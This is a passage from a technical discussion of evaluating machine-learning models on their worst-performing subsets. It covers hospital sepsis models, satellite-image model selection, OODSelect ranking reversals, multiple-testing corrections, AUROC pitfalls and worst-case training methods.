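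Matching the testing rates is a sensible way to choose α, but it doesn't guarantee the first condition. Testing was 2.1 times as common at Hospital B as at Hospital A overall. Setting α = 0.39 allows up to a 2.6-fold increase, but that limit applies separately to every combination of age, sex and sepsis. If doctors tested 2% of young men without sepsis at Hospital A and 10% at Hospital B, α would have to be 0.2 or lower.

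The hospitals also differed in the prevalence of sepsis, which the analysis held fixed. Sepsis affected 2.1% of patients at Hospital A and 2.8% at Hospital B, so a program that never predicted sepsis would have an accuracy of 97.9% at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B, regardless of what the doctors tested. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria describe the loss of accuracy from doubling the testing rate as small, so the difference in prevalence could explain part of the drop at Hospital B.

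A small drop also makes the result more likely to fall inside the confidence interval. The worst 39% contains about 3,900 patients. If the model's accuracy on them is around 97%, the interval extends about half a percentage point in each direction, and half a point may be a large part of the difference between the hospitals.

Accuracy did not fall far below the estimate, which is encouraging. A large shortfall would have meant that the conditions for the limit did not hold, even for two hospitals in one network with patients of similar age and sex. But one pair of similar hospitals can't show how often the limit would hold elsewhere.

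The close match also doesn't mean that the limit predicts accuracy elsewhere. Another hospital might test 23% of its patients but order the additional tests mostly for people the model diagnoses well. The model's accuracy there would be well above the limit, as at the rural hospital in the example.

### Comparing the sepsis model with two alternatives

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria trained a second random forest to cope better with changes in how doctors order tests. Doctors tend to order tests for patients they suspect of having sepsis, so an ordinary model can learn to treat a test order as a sign of sepsis. To counter this, the researchers estimated how likely each patient's test orders were, given the patient's age, sex and sepsis status, and weighted each training case by 1 divided by this probability. This makes patients with unusual orders count for more, and in the weighted data testing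 is roughly unrelated to sepsis.

When each model was measured on its own worst-performing subset, the second model outperformed the first by a wider margin as the subsets shrank. The difference was statistically significant for subsets of 10% or less. We would expect this from the second model's design, which suggests that the method can distinguish a more stable model from a less stable one. But the check at Hospital B covered only the first model, so the study doesn't show that the second is more accurate in a real new setting.

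The team concludes that the ordinary model is safe relative to the standard of care because it is more accurate than the qSOFA score. Accuracy is a poor basis for that conclusion. The analysis keeps the prevalence of sepsis at about 2.1% in every subset, so a program that never predicted sepsis would be about 97.9% accurate on all of them. qSOFA could be less accurate because it raises more false alarms, even if it detects more of the patients who have sepsis. Comparing sensitivity would be more informative, but the worst 10% of the evaluation dataset contains only about 21 patients with sepsis, too few to estimate it precisely.

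### Choosing between satellite-image models

Li and colleagues used worst-performing subsets to choose between models before seeing data from a later period. They compared four neural networks that classify satellite images by land use. Three were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two of these were DenseNets, one trained to minimize the average loss (ERM) and the other with an added penalty meant to make it rely on patterns that hold across domains (IRM). The third, DPN-68, had a different architecture. The fourth network, CLIP WiSE-FT, averages the parameters of the original CLIP network with those of a version trained further on satellite images.

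All four models had an accuracy of about 60% on 11,483 images from 2002–2013, but their losses on the worst-performing subsets differed much more. When the correct category was left out of W, the CLIP-based model had a substantially lower loss than the others, and the gap grew as α shrank. Li and colleagues then tested all four models on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss in Africa, 2016–2018 |
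|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The CLIP-based model did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all the models were least accurate. Selecting a model by average accuracy on the older images would have left three tied. Selecting by average loss would have led to DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest accuracy on the later images, although its loss there was the second lowest.

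The method predicted a larger difference in loss than in accuracy. The CLIP-based model's advantage in accuracy was 3 to 5 percentage points overall and 5 to 7 in Africa, where it still misclassified 62% of the images. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct category. Giving all 62 categories the same probability would produce a loss of about 4.13. In Africa, the three ImageNet-based models had higher losses than this even though they classified nearly a third of the images correctly, so they must have given the correct category a very low probability on many of the others. The high losses on their worst-performing subsets may therefore have reflected overconfidence as much as a larger number of errors.

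This is one correct choice among four models, and a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Three of the models also had the same kind of initial training, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had found such models robust. A stronger test would compare the rankings of many models before and after the change of setting.

The study also tested only the ranking of the models, not the upper limit. If W includes the year, the first condition fails, because a dataset that ends in 2013 contains no images from 2016.

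### Where the usual ranking reverses

Across many models and datasets, researchers have found that models with higher accuracy in the original setting usually have higher accuracy in a new one too. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether it holds throughout the new data or only on average. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the new cases on which the ranking reverses:

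1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from the first setting, and measure their accuracy on other cases from that setting.
2. Run the models on labelled cases from the second setting, and record which cases each model gets right.
3. Find a subset of a chosen size for which the correlation between the models' accuracy in the first setting and their accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.

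There are too many possible subsets to check each one, so OODSelect gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the correlation. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to the chosen subset size.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. The table gives the largest subsets they found that met this standard.

| Data from the new setting | Cases | Largest subset with a reversal | Share of cases | Models |
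|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tissue slides, tumour or normal, one hospital (Camelyon) | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon) | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
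| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For chest X-rays, the team trained models on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding, then tested them on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all the new X-rays and −0.60 on the selected 55,000, which made up 77% of them. Both figures can hold if the better models have a very large advantage on the remaining images. For example, if one model is 5 percentage points more accurate than another overall but 2 points less accurate on the selected images, it must be about 28 points more accurate on the other 23%.

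A search through so many subsets could find reversals by chance. To check for this, Salaudeen and colleagues used some of the models to select the cases and different ones to measure the correlation. The reversal remained, and in the X-ray data it was weaker but still present when the two sets of models had different kinds of architecture. Randomly chosen subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The reversals therefore didn't arise by chance from the particular models used. But the team selected the cases and measured the correlation on the same data, so the results don't show that similar new cases would behave the same way.

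Testing that would first require a description of the kind of example the subset contains. In the wildlife data, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while those left out include bobcats in the centre of the picture in daylight. In the X-ray data, the label "Pleural Other", for certain abnormalities of the lining around the lungs, had a prevalence of 61% overall and 68% in the subset. The label was therefore about 1.1 times as common in the subset as overall, and the maximum ratio for a subset of this size is 1.3. The study reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but the prevalence figures show only that these patients were more common in the subset. A direct test would measure the correlation between overall performance and performance on all patients with such a condition.

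Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe the selected images, but report that the results were inconsistent. One suggestion for the VLCS data was "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS consists of ordinary photographs.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT EECS, the department of several of the researchers, quotes one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Often it won't be, because at a correlation of −0.3, accuracy in the first setting accounts for only about 9% of the variation in models' accuracy on the subset. Even the worst model may be fairly accurate. In the tissue-slide data, every model did better than chance on the selected cases.

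### What OODSelect adds

OODSelect selects different cases from those in a single model's worst-performing subset. If every model misdiagnoses a certain kind of patient, those patients belong in each model's worst-performing subset, but they don't help OODSelect because they don't distinguish better models from worse ones. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the correlation was close to zero on the cases their models misclassified most often. A subset with a strong reversal can include many cases that most of the models get right.

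OODSelect also needs labelled cases from the new setting, so it can't be used to warn of failures before anyone has collected them. It selects cases by whether the models got them right or wrong, and doesn't use a list of features W.

The reversals are still a reason for caution about the upper limit. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations, patterns that help a model in the first setting but mislead it in the second. MIT EECS gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to accompany a disease. A model that relies on the marking will do well at that hospital and may miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use it.

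Data from the first hospital can reveal this weakness only if some of its patients with the disease have unmarked X-rays and W records the marking or something closely related to it. Otherwise, among patients with the same value of W, the model will have a higher error rate at the second hospital than at the first. The second condition then fails, and the model's error rate at the second hospital can exceed the limit.

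## When does a low-performing subset mislead?

Even on the original dataset, a poor score for one group doesn't prove that the model has a fault there. An evaluator who looks at enough groups will find some that score badly by chance.

### Chance findings

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% on every kind of case, and an evaluator divides 5,000 cases at random into 100 groups of 50. The average group contains five errors, but the worst will typically contain about 11, an error rate of 22%. An evaluator who saw only that group would think the model errs twice as often there as elsewhere.

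The most direct check is to measure the model on new cases of the same kind. In this example, the error rate on 50 new cases would average 10% and would reach 22% again less than 1% of the time. But with so few cases, the evaluator can also dismiss a real failure. Suppose the evaluator accepts a finding only if the model makes at least ten errors on the new cases, which would happen 2.5% of the time if the true error rate were 10%. A group with a true error rate of 20% would still fail this test 44% of the time.

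Few evaluators have a second dataset, so they usually have to split the one they have. AFISP finds, tests and reports on its groups using the same cases, so a user who wants an independent check has to hold some back.

Subbaswamy and colleagues had the data for such a check in their hospital study. At four of the five hospitals, 80% of the stays had not been used to train the model or find the groups. The researchers used these stays only to test whether retraining would help.

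### Testing many groups at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives two ways to allow for the number of groups. One controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. This is less strict than the Holm–Bonferroni correction in the hospital study, which limits the chance of even one false alarm. Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring it safe, so the looser standard suits a search for failures.

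They first calculate a p-value for each group, using the spread of its results over resampled datasets as the standard error. Drawing more resamples therefore doesn't in itself shrink the p-value, as it appears to in the hospital study's test. They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 100 groups and a false discovery rate of 10%, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.001, the second smallest with 0.002, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

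Cherian and Candès tried this on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They examined about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age, looking for false positive rates more than five percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25.

Their other method gives a margin of error for every group, such that all the margins hold at once with a chosen probability. It has five steps:

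1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats.
2. For every group, calculate how far its average loss has moved from the original value, scaled to allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these scaled differences.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded differences stay below.
5. Convert that value into a margin for each group.

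Step 3 uses the most extreme group in every resampled dataset, so the margins already allow for the search. The evaluator can choose which groups to report after seeing all the results, as long as the groups belong to a collection fixed beforehand, such as all 34,716 slices of the hospital data. The method also accounts for overlap between groups. "Sepsis" and "sepsis and anemia" share many patients, so their results tend to move together, and a correction without this adjustment would be too cautious.

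In one simulation with 4,000 cases, Cherian and Candès tested prediction ranges designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, examining 1,275 intervals of the input variable. They could say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval that covered a fifth of the variable's span.

The margins are much wider for small groups. With the settings in that simulation, halving a group's size multiplies its margin by 1.4 if the group makes up well over 1% of the data, but by 4 if it makes up less. The guarantee also applies only to large datasets. Margins designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in about 82% to 84% of trials with 100 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) adds that the bounds assume a fixed prediction model, so an evaluator has to repeat the audit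 after retraining.

In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) propose using artificial test data for groups with very few cases. They train a generative model on the real test cases and use it to produce many more cases for the small group. They report that this estimates performance on small groups more accurately than the real cases alone, because the generative model can apply patterns from the whole dataset. They also train several generative models and use the disagreement between them to measure uncertainty.

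However, van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect generative model can add its own noise. Such a model may also be least reliable for discovering failures. If a predictive model fails on a few patients because their illness follows an unusual course, a generative model trained on so few examples may generate typical patients instead and hide the failure.

### Outcomes that no model could predict

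A group's loss can also be consistently high because its outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of patient deteriorate, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 70%. The best possible model gives each of these patients a risk of 30%, and its average squared loss is 0.21. For patients with a 2% risk, the best possible model has a loss of about 0.02. The worst-performing subset will consist mostly of the first kind of patient, even though the model does as well as possible on both.

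Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected loss into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples of the same size. Noise is the loss of the best possible prediction. Bias is the extra loss because the average of the trained models' predictions differs from the best one. Variance is the extra loss because the individual predictions differ from their average. For squared loss,

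expected loss = noise + bias + variance.

Suppose that for the patients with a 30% risk, the models predict 20% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Bias and variance then each add 0.01 to the loss, which rises from 0.21 to 0.23.

| Part | Loss in the example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.21 | Recording more informative features |
| Bias | 0.01 | A more flexible type of model |
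| Variance | 0.01 | More training cases from the group |

An evaluator can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but noise and bias are much harder to separate. Chen and colleagues therefore also fit a learning curve, a × n^(−b) + d, where n is the number of training cases and d is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

They applied this to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curve suggested that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The overall error rate, however, was higher for men. One estimate of the noise was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so men's incomes may be harder to predict from these features.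 All these figures depend on assumptions about the data or the shape of the curve.

### Comparison with a reference model

A simpler check is to run a second model on the same cases. Chen and colleagues point out that the noise cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's. This is exactly true for squared loss, but with error rates, noise shrinks the difference between the models. Suppose a model makes the best possible yes-or-no prediction for 80% of patients and the opposite prediction for the rest. If 2% of the patients deteriorate, its error rate is about 19 percentage points above the lowest possible. If 30% deteriorate, the difference is only 8 points. A small gap between two models on a hard group can therefore reflect a serious flaw.

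The hospital study compared the main model's AUROC on each group with the baseline model's AUROC on the whole dataset, not on the same group. If the baseline had scored 0.75 on patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease, the main model's 0.81 would have been an improvement for them. The sepsis study's comparison with qSOFA was better in this respect because it tested the model and qSOFA on the same patients.

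The evaluator can also subtract the reference model's loss from the main model's loss on each case before fitting the loss model. The worst-performing subset then contains the cases on which the main model falls furthest behind the reference model. This would miss any failure the two models share, so it is best to do it alongside the ordinary analysis.

### Wrong labels

A subset sometimes appears to perform poorly because its recorded answers are wrong where the model is right. If a model erred on 5% of the cases in a group, and 10% of the group's labels were wrong at random, the measured error rate would be about 14%. Averaging over similar cases keeps a few scattered label errors from dominating the results, as in the Amazon reviews that d'Eon and colleagues studied. Averaging doesn't help when the wrong labels are concentrated in one group, for example because one clinic records diagnoses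 carelessly.

An expert can check the group's labels by relabeling a random sample without seeing the model's predictions. The sample should include cases the model apparently got right, since reviewing only its apparent errors can only make the model look better. But some labels can't be checked afterwards, such as whether a patient had an infection that nobody tested for.

Wrong labels can also hide a failure. If doctors often miss a disease in women, a model trained on their diagnoses may learn to miss it too, and its predictions will agree with the wrong labels in the evaluation dataset. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

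### How AUROC can fall for a perfect model

Subbaswamy and colleagues selected the worst-performing subset by expected loss but reported its AUROC. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so it depends on how much their risks differ. The following example shows how far AUROC can fall even if the model gives every patient exactly the right risk and W distinguishes the three kinds of patient.

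| Patients | True and predicted risk | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 500 | 60% | 0.24 |

The AUROC for all 10,000 patients is 0.90. The worst 10%, the patients with risks of 40% and 60%, has an AUROC of 0.60. It is lower because removing the low-risk patients also removes the easy comparisons. The same effect could explain some of the fall in AUROC in the hospital study.

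To test whether the mix of patients explains a subset's low AUROC, the evaluator can draw an artificial outcome for each patient from the model's predicted risk, as Zhang and Neill do in their scan. The mix explains the low score if the AUROC on these artificial outcomes is about as low as the real one. A model can still pass this test when it fails to use useful information. For example, a model that gives everyone in a group the same, correct average risk has an AUROC of 0.5 on both the real and the artificial outcomes.

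Ranking groups by loss can also hide a low AUROC. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using data on 212,140 patients at Stanford. Groups with higher death rates generally had higher losses, but the groups' ranking by loss was essentially unrelated to their ranking by AUROC. The AUROC was 0.73 both for patients aged 18 to 30 and for those aged 75 to 90, although the figure for the younger group was imprecise. The death rate was 0.7% in the younger group and 4.1% in the older one. Predicting each group's death rate for every patient in it would give a baseline cross-entropy loss of about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. A subset selected by loss would therefore favour the older patients and could leave out the younger ones. Pfohl and colleagues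 tried subtracting this baseline from each group's loss when training some of their models.

### When a higher AUROC is not reassuring

*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how the mix of patients can affect comparisons between groups. It examines a model that predicts which patients will still be taking opioids months after surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although Black patients made up less than 5% of the data. Black patients also varied more than White patients in predicted risk, other illnesses and neighbourhood disadvantage.

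The team matched each Black patient with the one or two most similar White patients. The AUROC stayed at 0.93 for Black patients and was 0.88 or 0.89 for the matched White patients, depending on the number of matches, so the gap shrank from about 0.07 to about 0.04 or 0.05. A second model showed a similar pattern.

Judging by the figures, differences in recorded characteristics appear to explain less than half of the gap, though Ladhania and colleagues conclude that they are enough to explain much of it. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but matching left far fewer White patients in the comparison, which makes any gap harder to detect. The researchers acknowledge that unrecorded differences or errors in the labels could also contribute.

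They recommend adding a matched comparison whenever someone reports AUROC by group. Matching is harder for a worst-performing subset, because its members differ from everyone else in W by definition and may have no close matches. Reporting other measures is easier. In the opioid study, specificity was lower for Black patients even though their AUROC was higher, so a larger share of the Black patients who stopped taking opioids received a false alarm.

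A group's false positive rate also depends on its mix of risks. In the COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès found unusually many false positives among people under 25, while Zhang and Neill found that the predicted risks for young men were too low. Both can be true, because if many people in a group have a high risk, many will be above the cut-off for "high risk", including some who don't reoffend.

### Failures that don't show up

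A group on which the model fails may be missing from the data. If a random sample of 10,000 patients includes nobody with a certain condition, the condition could still affect up to about 3 in 10,000 people in the population, at 95% confidence. The condition could be much more common at another hospital.

Other groups are present but too rare to stand out. If a model has an error rate of 40% on a group of ten patients and 5.5% on everyone else, it will make about four errors on the group. A group of ten with a 5.5% error rate has only a 0.15% chance of four or more errors, but among 34,716 such groups, about 50 would have that many by chance. To confirm the failure, the evaluator needs either more of these patients or a reason to suspect the group before searching.

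A failing group can also be fairly large but impossible to identify from W. Group C in the four-group example has 3,000 patients and an error rate of 5%. Suppose 300 of them have an unrecorded condition that raises their error rate to 32%, while the rate for the other 2,700 is 2%. No subset fraction would reveal these 300 patients, because the loss model can't distinguish them from the rest of the group.

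Chen and colleagues suggest using groups with unexplained errors to decide what else to record. In the census data, the model missed 41% of the women and 16% of the men who were high earners in managerial jobs. The gap was much smaller in other occupations. They suggest that more detailed job categories might help, though they didn't test this.

Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend repeating the search after deployment, when new groups appear and rare ones become large enough to study. By then, the model has already made errors on real patients. Its alerts can also change the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the useful alert may look like a false alarm in the records.

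### Does more training data help?

A poor score is most useful if it leads to a better model. In the hospital study, the team tested whether more training data would help the group with the lowest AUROC, patients with anemia and nonspecific lung disease. They kept the rest of the training data fixed, added different numbers of patients from this group, and retrained the model each time. They averaged the results over ten random samples.

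The group's AUROC rose as Subbaswamy and colleagues added patients to the training data. With 2,000 of them included, it was comparable to many of the other 12 groups' AUROCs. The model's AUROC on the full evaluation dataset improved too. They describe the gap as largely fixable, but the AUROCs of those other groups were all below their own threshold of 0.944.

The extra patients also came from hospitals that the original model had not been trained on, while the evaluation dataset included patients from all five. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how those hospitals treat and record patients. Adding the same number of patients from those hospitals, but without these two conditions, would have shown how much of the improvement came from this.

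### Does training for the worst case help?

Another approach, distributionally robust optimization, changes the training method instead of the data. It gives more weight during training to the groups on which the model currently does worst. Pfohl and colleagues compared several versions of this method with ordinary training on five prediction tasks, using health records from three databases. They also tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in the training data, and choosing models by their worst group's performance.

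These methods rarely did better than ordinary training, on the worst group or on the others. When the groups were defined by age, some versions of robust optimization made predictions worse, especially for younger patients. The study concludes that improving performance on a group may require data from more of its patients or more informative features. It defined groups by one demographic characteristic at a time, so it didn't test the groups that combine characteristics or have no label, which a worst-performing subset can reveal.

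Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) obtained more varied results in *Change is Hard*, which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, using over 10,000 trained models. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group when the methods had no group labels. Besides Waterbirds, it includes two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs.

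| Training method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | MultiNLI | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 41.7 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 59.9 |
| Focus on the cases with the highest losses (CVaRDRO) | 75.5 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 57.8 |
| Focus on the worst class (GroupDRO) | 73.1 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary training, then retraining the last layer on balanced classes (DFR) | 89.0 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 66.2 |

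CVaRDRO is the closest of these to training on the worst-performing subset, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training on average. One likely reason is that it ranks cases by individual loss, so it can give extra weight to mislabelled and unpredictable cases.

Other methods helped when the model relied on a misleading clue, such as the background in Waterbirds, or when one class was rare. They helped little when the training data had few examples with certain characteristics, and Yang and colleagues found no improvement when it had none.

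Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured performance. Worst-group accuracy can rise when a model simply predicts a rare disease more often, because it then misses fewer sick patients. But AUROC doesn't change unless the model ranks patients differently. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. An evaluator who retrains a model to improve performance on its worst group should therefore check whether it now raises more false alarms.
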